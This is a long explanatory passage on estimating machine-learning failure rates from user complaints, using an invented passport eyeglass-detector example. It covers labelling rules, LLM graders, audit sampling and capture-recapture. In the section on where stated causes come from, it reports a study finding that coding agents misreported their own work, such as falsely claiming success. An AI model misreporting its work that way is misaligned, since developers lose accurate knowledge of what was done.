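A name like "clear frames" leaves too much open, so staff might write this rule for the invented detector:

> Count the photo if you can see skin through more than half of the rim around the lenses. Tinted rims count if skin shows through. Rimless glasses and thin metal frames do not count. If glare or blur hides the rims, mark "cannot tell".

The rule mentions only what is in the photo, so people can also apply it to photos the detector got right, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. "Frames too faint for the detector" would be useless as a rule because only a miss could show that the frames were too faint. Every photo in the slice would be a failure, so the failure rate would be 100% however good the detector was.

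Staff also need to apply the rule to the reported photos rather than to the travellers' descriptions, because someone in clear frames may have blamed the light, and someone else may describe thin silver rims as "clear".

Making the rule broader or narrower changes the slice and everything calculated from it. The figures below are invented, and the last column assumes that travellers report 20% of misses whatever they are wearing.

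| Rule | Photos that fit, of 100,000 | Reported photos that fit, of 200 | Overrepresentation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourless see-through rims only | 12,000 | 90 | 3.75 | 3.75% |
| All see-through rims (the rule above) | 20,000 | 120 | 3 | 3% |
| See-through rims, thin metal frames or no rims | 50,000 | 160 | 1.6 | 1.6% |

(The last two columns match because the overall failure rate in this scenario is 1%.) The broadest rule adds 30,000 more photos, of which the detector misses only about 0.7%, so the failure rate falls. But its slice contains 800 of the 1,000 misses, compared with 450 for the narrowest. A developer looking for a cause may prefer the narrow rule, and one deciding which travellers need a manual check may prefer the broad one.

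The people applying the rule should not know whether the detector succeeded. If they know that it missed a pair of glasses, they may be more inclined to count the frames as clear. In the extreme case, they would apply the broadest rule to the reported photos and the narrowest to the rest. Clear frames would then account for 80% of reports but about 12% of photos, an overrepresentation of almost 7, which none of the three rules produces when applied consistently.

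To prevent this, staff can shuffle the reported photos in with others, hide the detector's answers and have two people label each photo separately. If the two disagree, the rule probably needs another sentence. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which sorted failures of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, reviewers agreed only moderately at first, largely because borderline cases were ambiguous.

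### Deblinder

Cabrera and colleagues set out this approach for failure reports in 2021 and built a system for it called Deblinder. They trained an eyeglass detector on photos of celebrities, and it was over 99% accurate. They showed each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, three photos that the detector had got wrong and asked why it had failed. This produced 163 reports. Since the researchers chose the failures, the study did not measure which errors users notice or choose to report. The workers also saw no successes, so a worker who blamed rimless glasses could not know how often the detector recognised them.

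Deblinder picks out key phrases from the reports and represents each as a list of 300 numbers, based on how words are used in ordinary text. Another algorithm reduces these to two numbers, which give each phrase a position on a map. Phrases with similar meanings, such as "frames" and "rims", appear close together, and common phrases appear larger. A developer can click on a phrase to see its reports and photos, then collect those that support a hypothesis. But the positions reflect the meanings of words, so two neighbouring phrases may describe failures with different causes.

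Ten practitioners tried the system: eight doctoral students and two company developers, each with at least three years' machine learning experience. They had up to an hour, including interviews, and were asked for two or three hypotheses each. Seven proposed thin, clear or missing rims, five proposed dark or tinted lenses, and four proposed hidden eyes. Poor image quality and faces turned sideways were each mentioned twice. One person each proposed eyebrows confused with frames, a shadow over the eyes, and oddly positioned glasses.

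Cabrera and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that Deblinder brings out the most common patterns in a set of reports. That is plausible, but all ten participants saw the same 163 reports, so their agreement is not evidence that the detector fails more often on those slices. One participant did not realise at first that the reports covered only failures.

Three participants were also unsure how specific to be. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". Another started with a general hypothesis and narrowed it if testing did not confirm it. When the researchers tallied the results, they grouped thin, clear and missing rims together, much as the broadest rule in the table above does.

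Deblinder has two tools for checking a hypothesis. One lets the developer search Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for more examples, run the detector on them and mark each answer right or wrong. This adds correct cases, which error reports leave out, but photos from a web search are not a sample of the model's real inputs. A search for "clear glasses" might return well-lit fashion portraits, which differ from a passport kiosk's photos of tired travellers under its own lamps. The other tool allows a simple edit test, in which the developer darkens the clear frames in a failed photo and sees whether the answer changes. Participants tried one of the tools on images the researchers supplied, but the study gives no failure rate for any of their hypotheses.

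The researchers tested whether the hypotheses could improve the detector. They retrained it on celebrity photos plus 673 photos from Google Images, chosen to show clear glasses or partly covered faces. A control version used 644 ordinary web photos of people with and without glasses instead, and a baseline version used 600 more celebrity photos. They compared F1 scores, which combine missed glasses and false detections in one number. The version trained with the targeted photos scored highest at almost every training set size, though its advantage shrank as the sets grew.

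The control version also beat the baseline, so some of the improvement came simply from using web photos. The targeted photos did better still, which is good evidence that the hypotheses were useful. But clear glasses and covered faces went into the training set together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An overall F1 score also doesn't show whether the detector got better at recognising clear frames.

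### Hunting for errors, and describing successes too

Ten years earlier, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, had paid people to find a model's errors. One of their classifiers looked for hate speech on web pages, so that advertisers could avoid it. Workers submitted pages they thought the classifier would get wrong, and earned up to 50 cents for each error, with larger payments for errors it had made confidently.

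The hate speech classifier mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted. When people checked a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores, they found errors on only 9%. A second classifier, which looked for adult content, mislabeled over 25% of submitted pages and 16% of the comparison sample. None of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary web pages, because the workers deliberately chose difficult pages and the comparison sample contained an unusually large share of pages about which the classifier was unsure.

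The payment scheme also affected which errors people found. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers had to create a separate task for each kind of error. They also checked whether the errors had anything in common by training a new classifier on some of them and testing it on the rest. The new classifier performed fairly well, which suggests that many of the errors were systematic, but it did not produce a description that a person could apply to other pages.

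*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) describes a model's successes as well as its failures. Its system, Pandora, analysed an image-captioning model on 1,000 images chosen at random from a standard collection. Crowdworkers listed what each image showed and judged whether the caption would satisfy a visually impaired person. They approved 57.8% of the captions. Pandora grouped the images by content, and approval varied widely between groups. It was 80% for baseball, for example, and 58.6% for kitchens. For each group, Pandora then built a decision tree, which predicts failure through a series of yes-or-no questions. In the kitchen group, captions often failed when someone in the image was standing.

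The choice of membership rule also mattered here. When Pandora grouped images by the words the captioning model had detected instead of by the workers' lists, approval in the baseball group fell from 80% to 62.8%. The group then included images in which the model had wrongly detected baseball. The model also detected a cat in 20% of images, but only 3.8% contained one. The workers' lists still depended partly on the model, because workers made them by correcting its list of detected words.

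### Letting a language model do the sorting

Sorting thousands of complaints by hand is slow, and researchers now often give the job to a language model. To check the results, they have people label some of the same cases. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because two people who both say "no" most of the time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

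Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of AI agents on reasoning tasks, two people decided which of 17 error codes applied to each case. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but κ was 0.472, which implies that they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

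In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 conversations between developers and coding agents for moments when a developer objected to or corrected the agent's work. The first pass produced 29,896 records. A second pass removed almost half, because the model had often flagged behaviour that no developer had complained about, or blamed the agent when the relevant files were missing from the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 records and judged 93% of that sample to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled how and why the agent had gone wrong in each record.

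The table compares these results with two others. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model sorted users' messages into "collaborative" and "directive". Beesetty had native speakers of eleven languages judge whether a model had noticed a detail and then dropped or misused it.

| What the model labelled | Measure | Agreement between people | Model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
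| 17 kinds of error (*AlphaDiana*) | κ | 0.472 | 0.538 |
| How coding agents failed (Tang and colleagues) | Exact matches | 79% | 84% |
| Why coding agents failed (Tang and colleagues) | Exact matches | 65% | 72% |
| Style of users' messages (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*) | κ | 0.506 | 0.269 |
| Dropped details, original instructions (Beesetty) | κ | 0.659 | 0.147 |
| Dropped details, same instructions as people (Beesetty) | κ | 0.659 | 0.636 |

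GPT-5.4 seems to outperform the experts, but Tang and colleagues compared it with labels the two experts had agreed on after discussion, which are probably easier to match than either expert's first labels. Causes were harder to label than symptoms for both the model and the experts. In the chatbot study *Mind the Goal* (2025), people and models similarly disagreed more often about the root cause (17% of conversations) than about the other labels (13%). In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), κ was at least 0.595 for errors a reader could spot in one place and at most 0.211 for errors that required comparing several steps.

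The last two rows of the table both use Claude Sonnet 5 as the labelling model and differ only in its instructions. Once the model had the same definition, example and question as the human judges, it agreed with one of them almost as well as they agreed with each other. A developer who gets poor labels should therefore try rewriting the membership rule before changing the model.

If a language model also invents the categories, the results are harder to check. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a model this way to sort about 7,000 failures by 83 models into 17 categories, and reported 92% accuracy. But another language model judged the accuracy by choosing between the assigned category and a random alternative, so guessing would have scored 50%. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) compared model-made categories with experts'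 labels and reported agreement of κ = 0.725, though only for broad areas of failure.

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would group errors the same way a person had. A score of 1 means the groupings were identical, and a score near 0 means they matched no better than chance. GPT-4o and Gemini scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on artificial data, which GPT-4o had made by rewording a fixed list of problems many times. On real errors, they scored between 0.13 and 0.17. The boundaries between groups of real errors are less obvious, and the models also worked from GPT-4o's descriptions of the errors, some of which were wrong.

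Most of these studies treat an outside reader's label as the truth, but readers may misjudge what a user thought. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. GPT-5.1 predicted from each user's next message whether the user was dissatisfied. It scored about 26% on a measure of how well it ranked the dissatisfied messages above the others, where random guessing would score 17.8%. The best method reached about 33%. Evidently, many dissatisfied users don't make their dissatisfaction clear in their next message.

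### Where stated causes come from

Sorting can show that 120 travellers were wearing clear frames, but not how any of them arrived at a reason for the failure. Many users pick out whatever looks unusual in the case in front of them, as Cabrera and colleagues' workers did with rimless or reflective glasses. Others repeat what they have read, or start from what they expected of the product. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* concluded that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A traveller who has heard that face recognition fails in bad light may therefore blame the light.

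Users of a chatbot can also ask it why it made a mistake and paste the answer into their report. The model generates this explanation the same way as any other answer, so it can be plausible without describing what actually happened. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents had misreported the status of their own work, for example by falsely claiming success, in 22.58% of the episodes in which developers objected. This is a share of recorded problems, not of everything the agents reported. The misreports were about what the agents had done, not why, but they are a reason to doubt the agents' explanations too.

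Models also make mistakes when explaining errors, even when they are given the correct answer. Chirkova and colleagues gave several models the question, another model's wrong answer and the correct one. A separate model judged that the strongest models' explanations matched a human annotator's in about two thirds of cases. In one case, a grading program had rejected an answer because it did not contain the expected name in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the rejection to extra text in the answer, but extra text could not have caused it.

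Beesetty found that the labelling model often marked other models as having dropped a detail from two of the maths problems, but the translators' software had deleted a necessary clause from the Bengali and Chinese versions, so the models had answered the question they were given. None of the three studies asked models to explain their own errors and then tested the explanations by experiment, so they do not show how often such explanations are right.

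The passport detector cannot explain its decisions. A traveller could show the rejected photo to a chatbot, but the chatbot would have no access to the detector and could only guess from the picture, as the traveller can. The developer should therefore ask on the report form where the stated cause came from. If 30 travellers paste in explanations from the same chatbot, the developer has 30 failures to examine but perhaps only one guess about the cause.

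## How can the missing correct cases be recovered to estimate a failure rate?

Staff can recover the missing correct cases by checking some of the photos that nobody complained about. An *audit sample* is a set of cases drawn at random from the reference population, or from a known part of it, and checked for failure. In the invented passport example, the company sets aside the 200 reported photos and draws 1,000 at random from the other 99,800. Staff then check each one for glasses the detector missed. If they find 8 misses, the other 992 photos are correct cases of the kind the reports left out.

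### From 8 misses to a failure rate

The misses make up 0.8% of the audit sample. If the same share holds for all 99,800 unreported photos, about 798 of them are misses. Adding the 200 reported ones gives

$$200+\frac{8}{1{,}000}\times 99{,}800\approx 998$$

or about 1.0% of the month's 100,000 photos.

Another random sample of 1,000 photos might contain 5 misses or 12, so the estimate needs an interval. The Clopper–Pearson method, a common choice for small counts, finds the lowest and highest rates compatible with 8 misses in 1,000. At 95% confidence these are 0.35% and 1.57%, which correspond to 345 and 1,567 misses among the unreported photos. The 200 reported misses add no uncertainty because staff already know about them. Including them brings the total to between 545 and 1,767, a failure rate of about 0.55% to 1.77%. From the reports alone, staff could only have concluded that the rate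 was at least 0.2%.

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used the same calculation to estimate the number of breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports supplied 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers also read the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random. Of these, 12 were among the 64, and 19 of the other 188 had a recurrence that was missing from the reports. Applying that rate to all 965 patients outside the 64 gives 97.5 missing recurrences, for a total of about 161.5 and a 95% interval of 130 to 204. The random sample alone gave almost the same estimate, 159.5, but a wider interval of 118 to 210. In the paper's simulations, the method also worked when the reports were far from representative, because it uses them only as a list of known cases.

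The calculation assumes that every report is true. Ge, Zhang and colleagues removed this assumption in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) by multiplying the number of reports by the share that turn out to be true. If the passport staff found that the detector had been right in 20 of the 200 reported photos, they would count 180 reported misses, and the estimated total would fall to about 978.

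### Auditing each slice

An overall audit can't distinguish the unequal-failure scenario from the unequal-reporting one, since both leave 800 misses unreported. To tell them apart, staff need to audit 1,000 unreported photos of each frame type separately. About one photo in five shows clear frames, so staff would have to look through roughly 5,000 photos to find 1,000 with clear frames.

In the unequal-failure case, the detector misses 600 pairs of clear frames and travellers report 120, which leaves 480 misses among 19,880 unreported photos. The audit should find about 24 of these misses. The table gives the expected result for each slice and the resulting estimates.

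| Invented scenario | Frames | Misses expected in 1,000 | Reported + estimated unreported misses | Failure rate | Share of misses reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal failure | Clear | 24 | 120 + 477 = 597 | 3.0% | 20% |
| Unequal failure | Other | 4 | 80 + 320 = 400 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Unequal reporting | Clear | 4 | 120 + 80 = 200 | 1.0% | 60% |
| Unequal reporting | Other | 9 | 80 + 719 = 799 | 1.0% | 10% |

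The audit gives the failure rate on its own, and dividing the reports by the estimated failures then gives the reporting probability.

Chance matters with such small counts. If staff find 24 misses in clear frames and 4 in the others, the 95% intervals are about 2.1% to 4.1% for clear frames and 0.2% to 1.1% for the others, so clear frames almost certainly fail more often. If they find 4 and 9, the intervals are about 0.7% to 1.6% and 0.5% to 1.8%. That is no evidence of a difference, although either group's failure rate could still be modestly higher.

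### Weighting an uneven sample

Clear frames now make up half of the audited photos but only a fifth of all photos. If staff simply pooled the unequal-failure results, they would find 28 misses in 2,000 photos, or 1.4%. The correct figure for unreported photos is 0.8%. To get it, they have to weight each slice by its share of the population:

$$\hat\theta=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of cases in slice $h$, $N$ is the total, and $\bar y_h$ is the share of audited cases in that slice that failed. Each audited photo of clear frames represents about 20 photos, and each other audited photo represents about 80.

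Omitting the sampling weights can change the estimate substantially. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, a 2026 study of Pali-to-English translation, oversampled passages considered risky. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 sampled items. The share was 28% in the riskiest group and between 1.4% and 4.6% in the other five. After weighting, the estimate for all 46,479 items was 2.9%.

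Sampling some groups more heavily is still often worthwhile, because it finds more failures for the same amount of work. The developer only has to know each case's chance of being sampled. If staff instead choose photos because they look difficult, nobody knows those chances, so weighting cannot correct the result.

### Comparing the reports with a random sample

A developer who only wants to compare two slices may not have time to audit thousands of photos. Epidemiologists have a design that takes less work, the *case-cohort study*, which compares people who fell ill with a random sample of the whole population. For the passport detector, staff would draw 200 photos at random from all 100,000, keeping any failures they draw, and record only the type of frame. Suppose 40 of the 200 show clear frames.

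If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of failures in clear and other frames, and $N_c$ and $N_o$ are the numbers of photos, then

$$\frac{a/b}{N_c/N_o}=\frac{a/N_c}{b/N_o}$$

The right-hand side is the relative risk of clear frames compared with other frames. The estimate of $a/b$ from the reports is 120/80 = 1.5, and the estimate of $N_c/N_o$ from the random sample is 40/160 = 0.25. The estimated relative risk is therefore 1.5/0.25 = 6, with an approximate 95% interval of 3.8 to 9.4.

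That is correct for unequal failure, where the rates are 3% and 0.5%. But the reports and the random sample would look the same with unequal reporting, where the true relative risk is 1. In *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (2023), Kerr, Greenland and colleagues derive the formula assuming no selection bias. Here that means travellers must be equally likely to report a miss whatever frames they wear. The interval does not account for violations of this assumption, and a larger random sample would not remove the resulting bias.

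With 200 photos, the design can still give a rough estimate of the population share needed to calculate overrepresentation. *Risk Ratio and Risk Difference Estimation in Case-cohort Studies* points out that one random sample can serve as the comparison for several outcomes, so staff could reuse the photos to study the detector's confident and borderline misses separately.

Comparing failures only with correct photos, as in a traditional case-control study, gives an odds ratio instead of a relative risk. In the unequal-failure scenario, complete data would give an odds ratio of about 6.15, which is close to the relative risk because failures are rare. The gap between the two widens as failures become more common.

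### Estimating the total from two complaint channels

An outside researcher may have complaints but no access to the unreported photos. *Capture-recapture*, which ecologists developed to count wildlife, seems to offer a way around this. To count fish, for example, ecologists catch and tag some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that software engineers use the same idea to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one catch.

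Suppose the passport office also receives 50 support tickets, each about a different missed pair of glasses, and 10 of those photos appear among the 200 reports as well. The reports then include 20% of the failures described in tickets. If they include 20% of all failures too, the total is

$$\frac{200\times 50}{10}=1{,}000$$

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 10 matches. Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces small-sample bias by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 at the end, gives 931. The interval formula used in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two disease registers, gives a range of about 477 to 1,385. Matching errors also affect the estimate. If staff overlooked two of the 10 matches because the tickets lacked photo numbers, the simple estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,250.

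The most difficult assumption is that the two channels are independent. Someone annoyed enough to fill in a form may also be more likely to write a ticket, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low (400 with 25 matches). Or travellers might read on the form that they needn't contact support, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high (2,500 with 4 matches).

Channels can also be dependent because some groups complain more about everything. In the unequal-reporting scenario, suppose people in clear frames are six times as likely to write a ticket as well as to fill in a form. Then 30 of the 50 tickets would concern clear frames. About 18 of these would also appear among the reports, along with 2 of the other 20 tickets. The estimate would be 200 × 50 / 20 = 500, half the true number. Separate calculations for each slice correct this:

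$$\frac{120\times 30}{18}=200 \qquad\qquad \frac{80\times 20}{2}=800$$

This is encouraging, but it works only if everyone within a slice is equally likely to complain, and the second estimate depends on just two matches.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to assess dependence between them. Even three may not be enough. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, examined English lists of problem drug users from treatment services, arrests and probation, which together covered 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual selection rule led to the highest estimate, which would have meant that 2.7% of adults used heroin or crack cocaine, a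 rate experts considered infeasible.

The difficulty arose partly because services refer people to one another. Jones and colleagues compare this to keeping some fish from the first catch and adding them to the second. A company creates the same problem if its support staff copy tickets into the error-report database. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that every such estimate requires an assumption that nobody can test with the lists, and that researchers should give no estimate if they cannot find a suitable assumption.

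Failures that nobody can notice are a further problem because they cannot appear in either channel. Suppose travellers cannot notice half of the 1,000 missed pairs. The 200 reports and 50 tickets then all come from the 500 noticeable misses, and if the channels are independent, about 20 cases appear in both. The resulting estimate of 500 would be correct for noticeable misses but would omit the unnoticeable ones, which adding complaint channels would not reveal. A random audit can find them, provided the people checking the photos can see the glasses.

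### Correcting a grader's mistakes

Checking thousands of cases by hand takes a lot of work, so developers often use an automated grader, such as a second detector or a language model. Its *sensitivity* is the share of failures it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of correct cases it passes. Suppose a grader for the passport photos has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. If 1% of 100,000 photos are true failures, the grader flags 900 of the 1,000 failures but also 2% of the 99,000 correct photos, or 1,980. That makes 2,880 flags, so counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 2.88%.

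The correction comes from writing down that calculation and solving it for the true rate $\theta$. With $p$ for the share flagged, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity,

$$p=Se\,\theta+(1-Sp)(1-\theta)=(Se+Sp-1)\,\theta+(1-Sp)$$

and therefore

$$\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}=\frac{0.0288+0.98-1}{0.90+0.98-1}=\frac{0.0088}{0.88}=1\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is exact if the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but when failures are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimate. If the grader flags 2.88% of cases, the estimated failure rate is about 1.6% with a specificity of 98.5%, about 0.4% with 97.5%, and negative, which is impossible, with 97%.

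Sensitivity and specificity usually have to come from a *calibration set*, cases that both people and the grader have checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar, then applied the correction to GPT-5.4's answers. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from under 1% to about 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the study recalculated its estimates with 10,000 simulated versions of the data.

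Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But none of the seven graders they assessed was accurate enough on this data to beat using the human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A grader has to be especially good to help with rare failures, as the passport example below shows.

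### Combining a grader with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* runs the grader on every case, has people check a random sample, and corrects the grader's overall failure rate by its average error in that sample. Suppose staff check 1,000 random photos and find 10 failures, while the grader flags 29 of the same photos. The grader's rate in the sample is 1.9 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from its 2.88% rate on all photos gives an estimated failure rate of 0.98%.

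A more general form includes a number $\lambda$ that sets how much weight the grader receives:

$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{all}}+\left(\bar y_{\text{sample}}-\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

where $\bar g$ is the share the grader flags and $\bar y$ is the share people judge to be failures. The calculation above has a $\lambda$ of 1, and a $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the grader. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is right on average, even with a terrible grader, so the developer can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval. Here it is about 0.31.

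Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show how many human labels this saves when comparing two systems. The share saved is about the squared correlation between the grader's score differences and the human ones, if unlabelled cases greatly outnumber labelled ones. The same reasoning applies to a single failure rate. The passport grader's correlation with the truth is about 0.52, so it would save about 27% of the labels. That is less than one might expect from its 90% sensitivity, because of the 1,980 false flags.

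The next table compares the methods in the invented example, where staff check 1,000 photos each time and the true failure rate is 1%. It gives approximate 95% margins in percentage points.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda$ = 1 | ±0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda$ = 0.31 | ±0.5 |
| People check 29 flagged and 971 unflagged photos, weighted | ±0.5 |
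| People check 500 flagged and 500 unflagged photos, weighted | ±0.3 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction and the untuned version of prediction-powered inference are worse than ignoring the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the tuned version of prediction-powered inference more efficient than Rogan–Gladen. Sampling flagged and unflagged photos in proportion to their numbers does as well as the tuned formula.

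Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much the same with real data. They divided cases into ten groups by the grader's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels with the weights described earlier. In their main tests, the best further correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. They recommend starting with this simple procedure, which requires no assumption about the grader's accuracy.

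The margin in the last row of the table is less trustworthy than the others, although that row looks best. The grader misses 100 failures, which are scattered among 97,120 unflagged photos. A random sample of 500 of these photos would contain no failures about 60% of the time, leaving staff with no evidence of the missed ones. If the sample contained one failure, it would count as 194 in the estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that unequal sampling can bring larger gains than further correction, but can increase the error when a grader gives confident scores to cases on which people's judgements vary.

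To handle scarce labels, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable. The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the cases into groups. A version that treats confident and unconfident grades separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were few.

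### When the grader is worse on one slice

A correction that works on one slice can be badly wrong on another, which distorts comparisons between them. Suppose clear frames are also hard for the passport grader, so that it catches only 30% of the misses there but still 90% elsewhere. If the true failure rate is 3% for clear frames and 0.5% for other frames, the grader would flag 2.84% of clear-frame photos. A developer who had measured the grader's sensitivity only on other frames, and used that 90% for clear frames, would estimate a clear-frame failure rate of 0.95%. The estimate for other frames would be correct, so the relative risk for clear frames would appear to be 1.9 when it is really 6.

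Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared sensitivity and specificity put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

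Fiedler suggests checking sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot distinguish right from wrong. With Mistral Large as the grader, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A low value or a large gap between two groups is a good reason for distrust, but a high value does not guarantee that the grader is reliable. If the passport grader had a sensitivity of 90% on every type of frame, it would score 0.88, but more than two thirds of its flags would be false. Developers should therefore collect human labels in every slice they intend to compare.

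### When the audit finds no failures

An audit of 1,000 photos with no failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $\theta$, the chance of finding none in $n$ random cases is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\theta$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$\theta=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 photos the upper bound is about 0.3%, so up to 299 of the 99,800 unreported photos could still be failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading about 100 records of an agent's work to learn how it fails, but cautions that a sample that small cannot give a stable rate for infrequent failures. If none of the 100 records contained a failure, the upper bound would still be 3%.

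Finding a few failures doesn't remove the need for a large sample. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 randomly chosen photos. For much rarer failures, random sampling may become impractical. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested ways to estimate how often fine-tuned models write faulty code. Its method became gradually less accurate as the number of labelled outputs fell, while direct sampling with the same number of labels found no examples of most of the failures studied.

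Researchers also tried producing failures more often than usual and then reweighting them to match their normal frequency. When the altered outputs covered the normal ones poorly, some estimates were far too low. Others were far too high because one rare failure received nearly all the weight. A developer who oversamples suspicious cases should therefore check whether the estimate depends on one or two of them.

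### Choosing what to count

Every failure rate also depends on its denominator. The passport example counts missed glasses per photo of someone wearing glasses. If the kiosks also photographed 300,000 people without glasses, the same 1,000 misses would be 0.25% of all photos. Either figure could be useful, but the lower one mostly reflects how many travellers don't wear glasses.

Developers can measure a chatbot's failures per request or the share of users who experience at least one, and the two figures can be very different. If 1,000 people each send 100 requests and the chatbot gets 1% wrong, there are 1,000 failures. If these are spread randomly across requests, about 63% of users will see at least one, since $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. If they all happen to 10 people whose language the chatbot handles badly, only 1% of users will see any. Anthropic reported both kinds of percentage when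 it investigated complaints about Claude in 2025.

The sample should match the rate's denominator. A random sample of requests works for a rate per request, but not for a rate per user, because it includes heavy users more often. To estimate a rate per user, staff should choose users at random and check all of their requests, or at least enough to know whether each person had a failure.

Requests from the same person also tend to fail together, so checking 50 requests from each of 20 users provides less information than checking 1,000 unrelated requests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs to calculate its intervals. A developer can resample whole users in the same way.

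### Cases that staff may not read

An audit requires people to be able to look at every case the random draw selects. For real conversations, that may be impossible because some users refuse to let staff read their chats, some business contracts forbid it, and a company may delete data before anyone thinks of checking it. For example, if the passport office deletes photos after a day, it has to choose the audit sample as the photos arrive.

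The audit covers only the cases that staff may read. Suppose 70% of the photos are available and the detector fails on 1% of them. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%. If availability is unrelated to failure, the true rate is probably near 1%. But the two may be related. For example, people who discuss sensitive subjects with a chatbot may be both less willing to share their chats and more likely to receive a bad answer.

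A company might instead run an automated grader on the private conversations and let staff see only the total number of flags. It would still have to calibrate the grader on conversations that people agreed to share. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can then be biased if the failure rate differs between the shared and private conversations. They also show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid despite that difference, but only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. Staff can't check that condition without reading some of the private conversations.

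## How do slice discovery methods find cases that fail together?

An audit can measure the failure rate of any slice that someone has thought to define. In the invented passport example, travellers told staff about clear frames, but the detector may also fail on a kind of photo that no traveller has described. *Slice discovery* methods search for such groups by computer, taking a set of cases, each marked right or wrong, and returning a list of groups. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a group as useful only if the model does worse inside it than outside and its members share something a person would recognise.

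### Why reports alone are not enough

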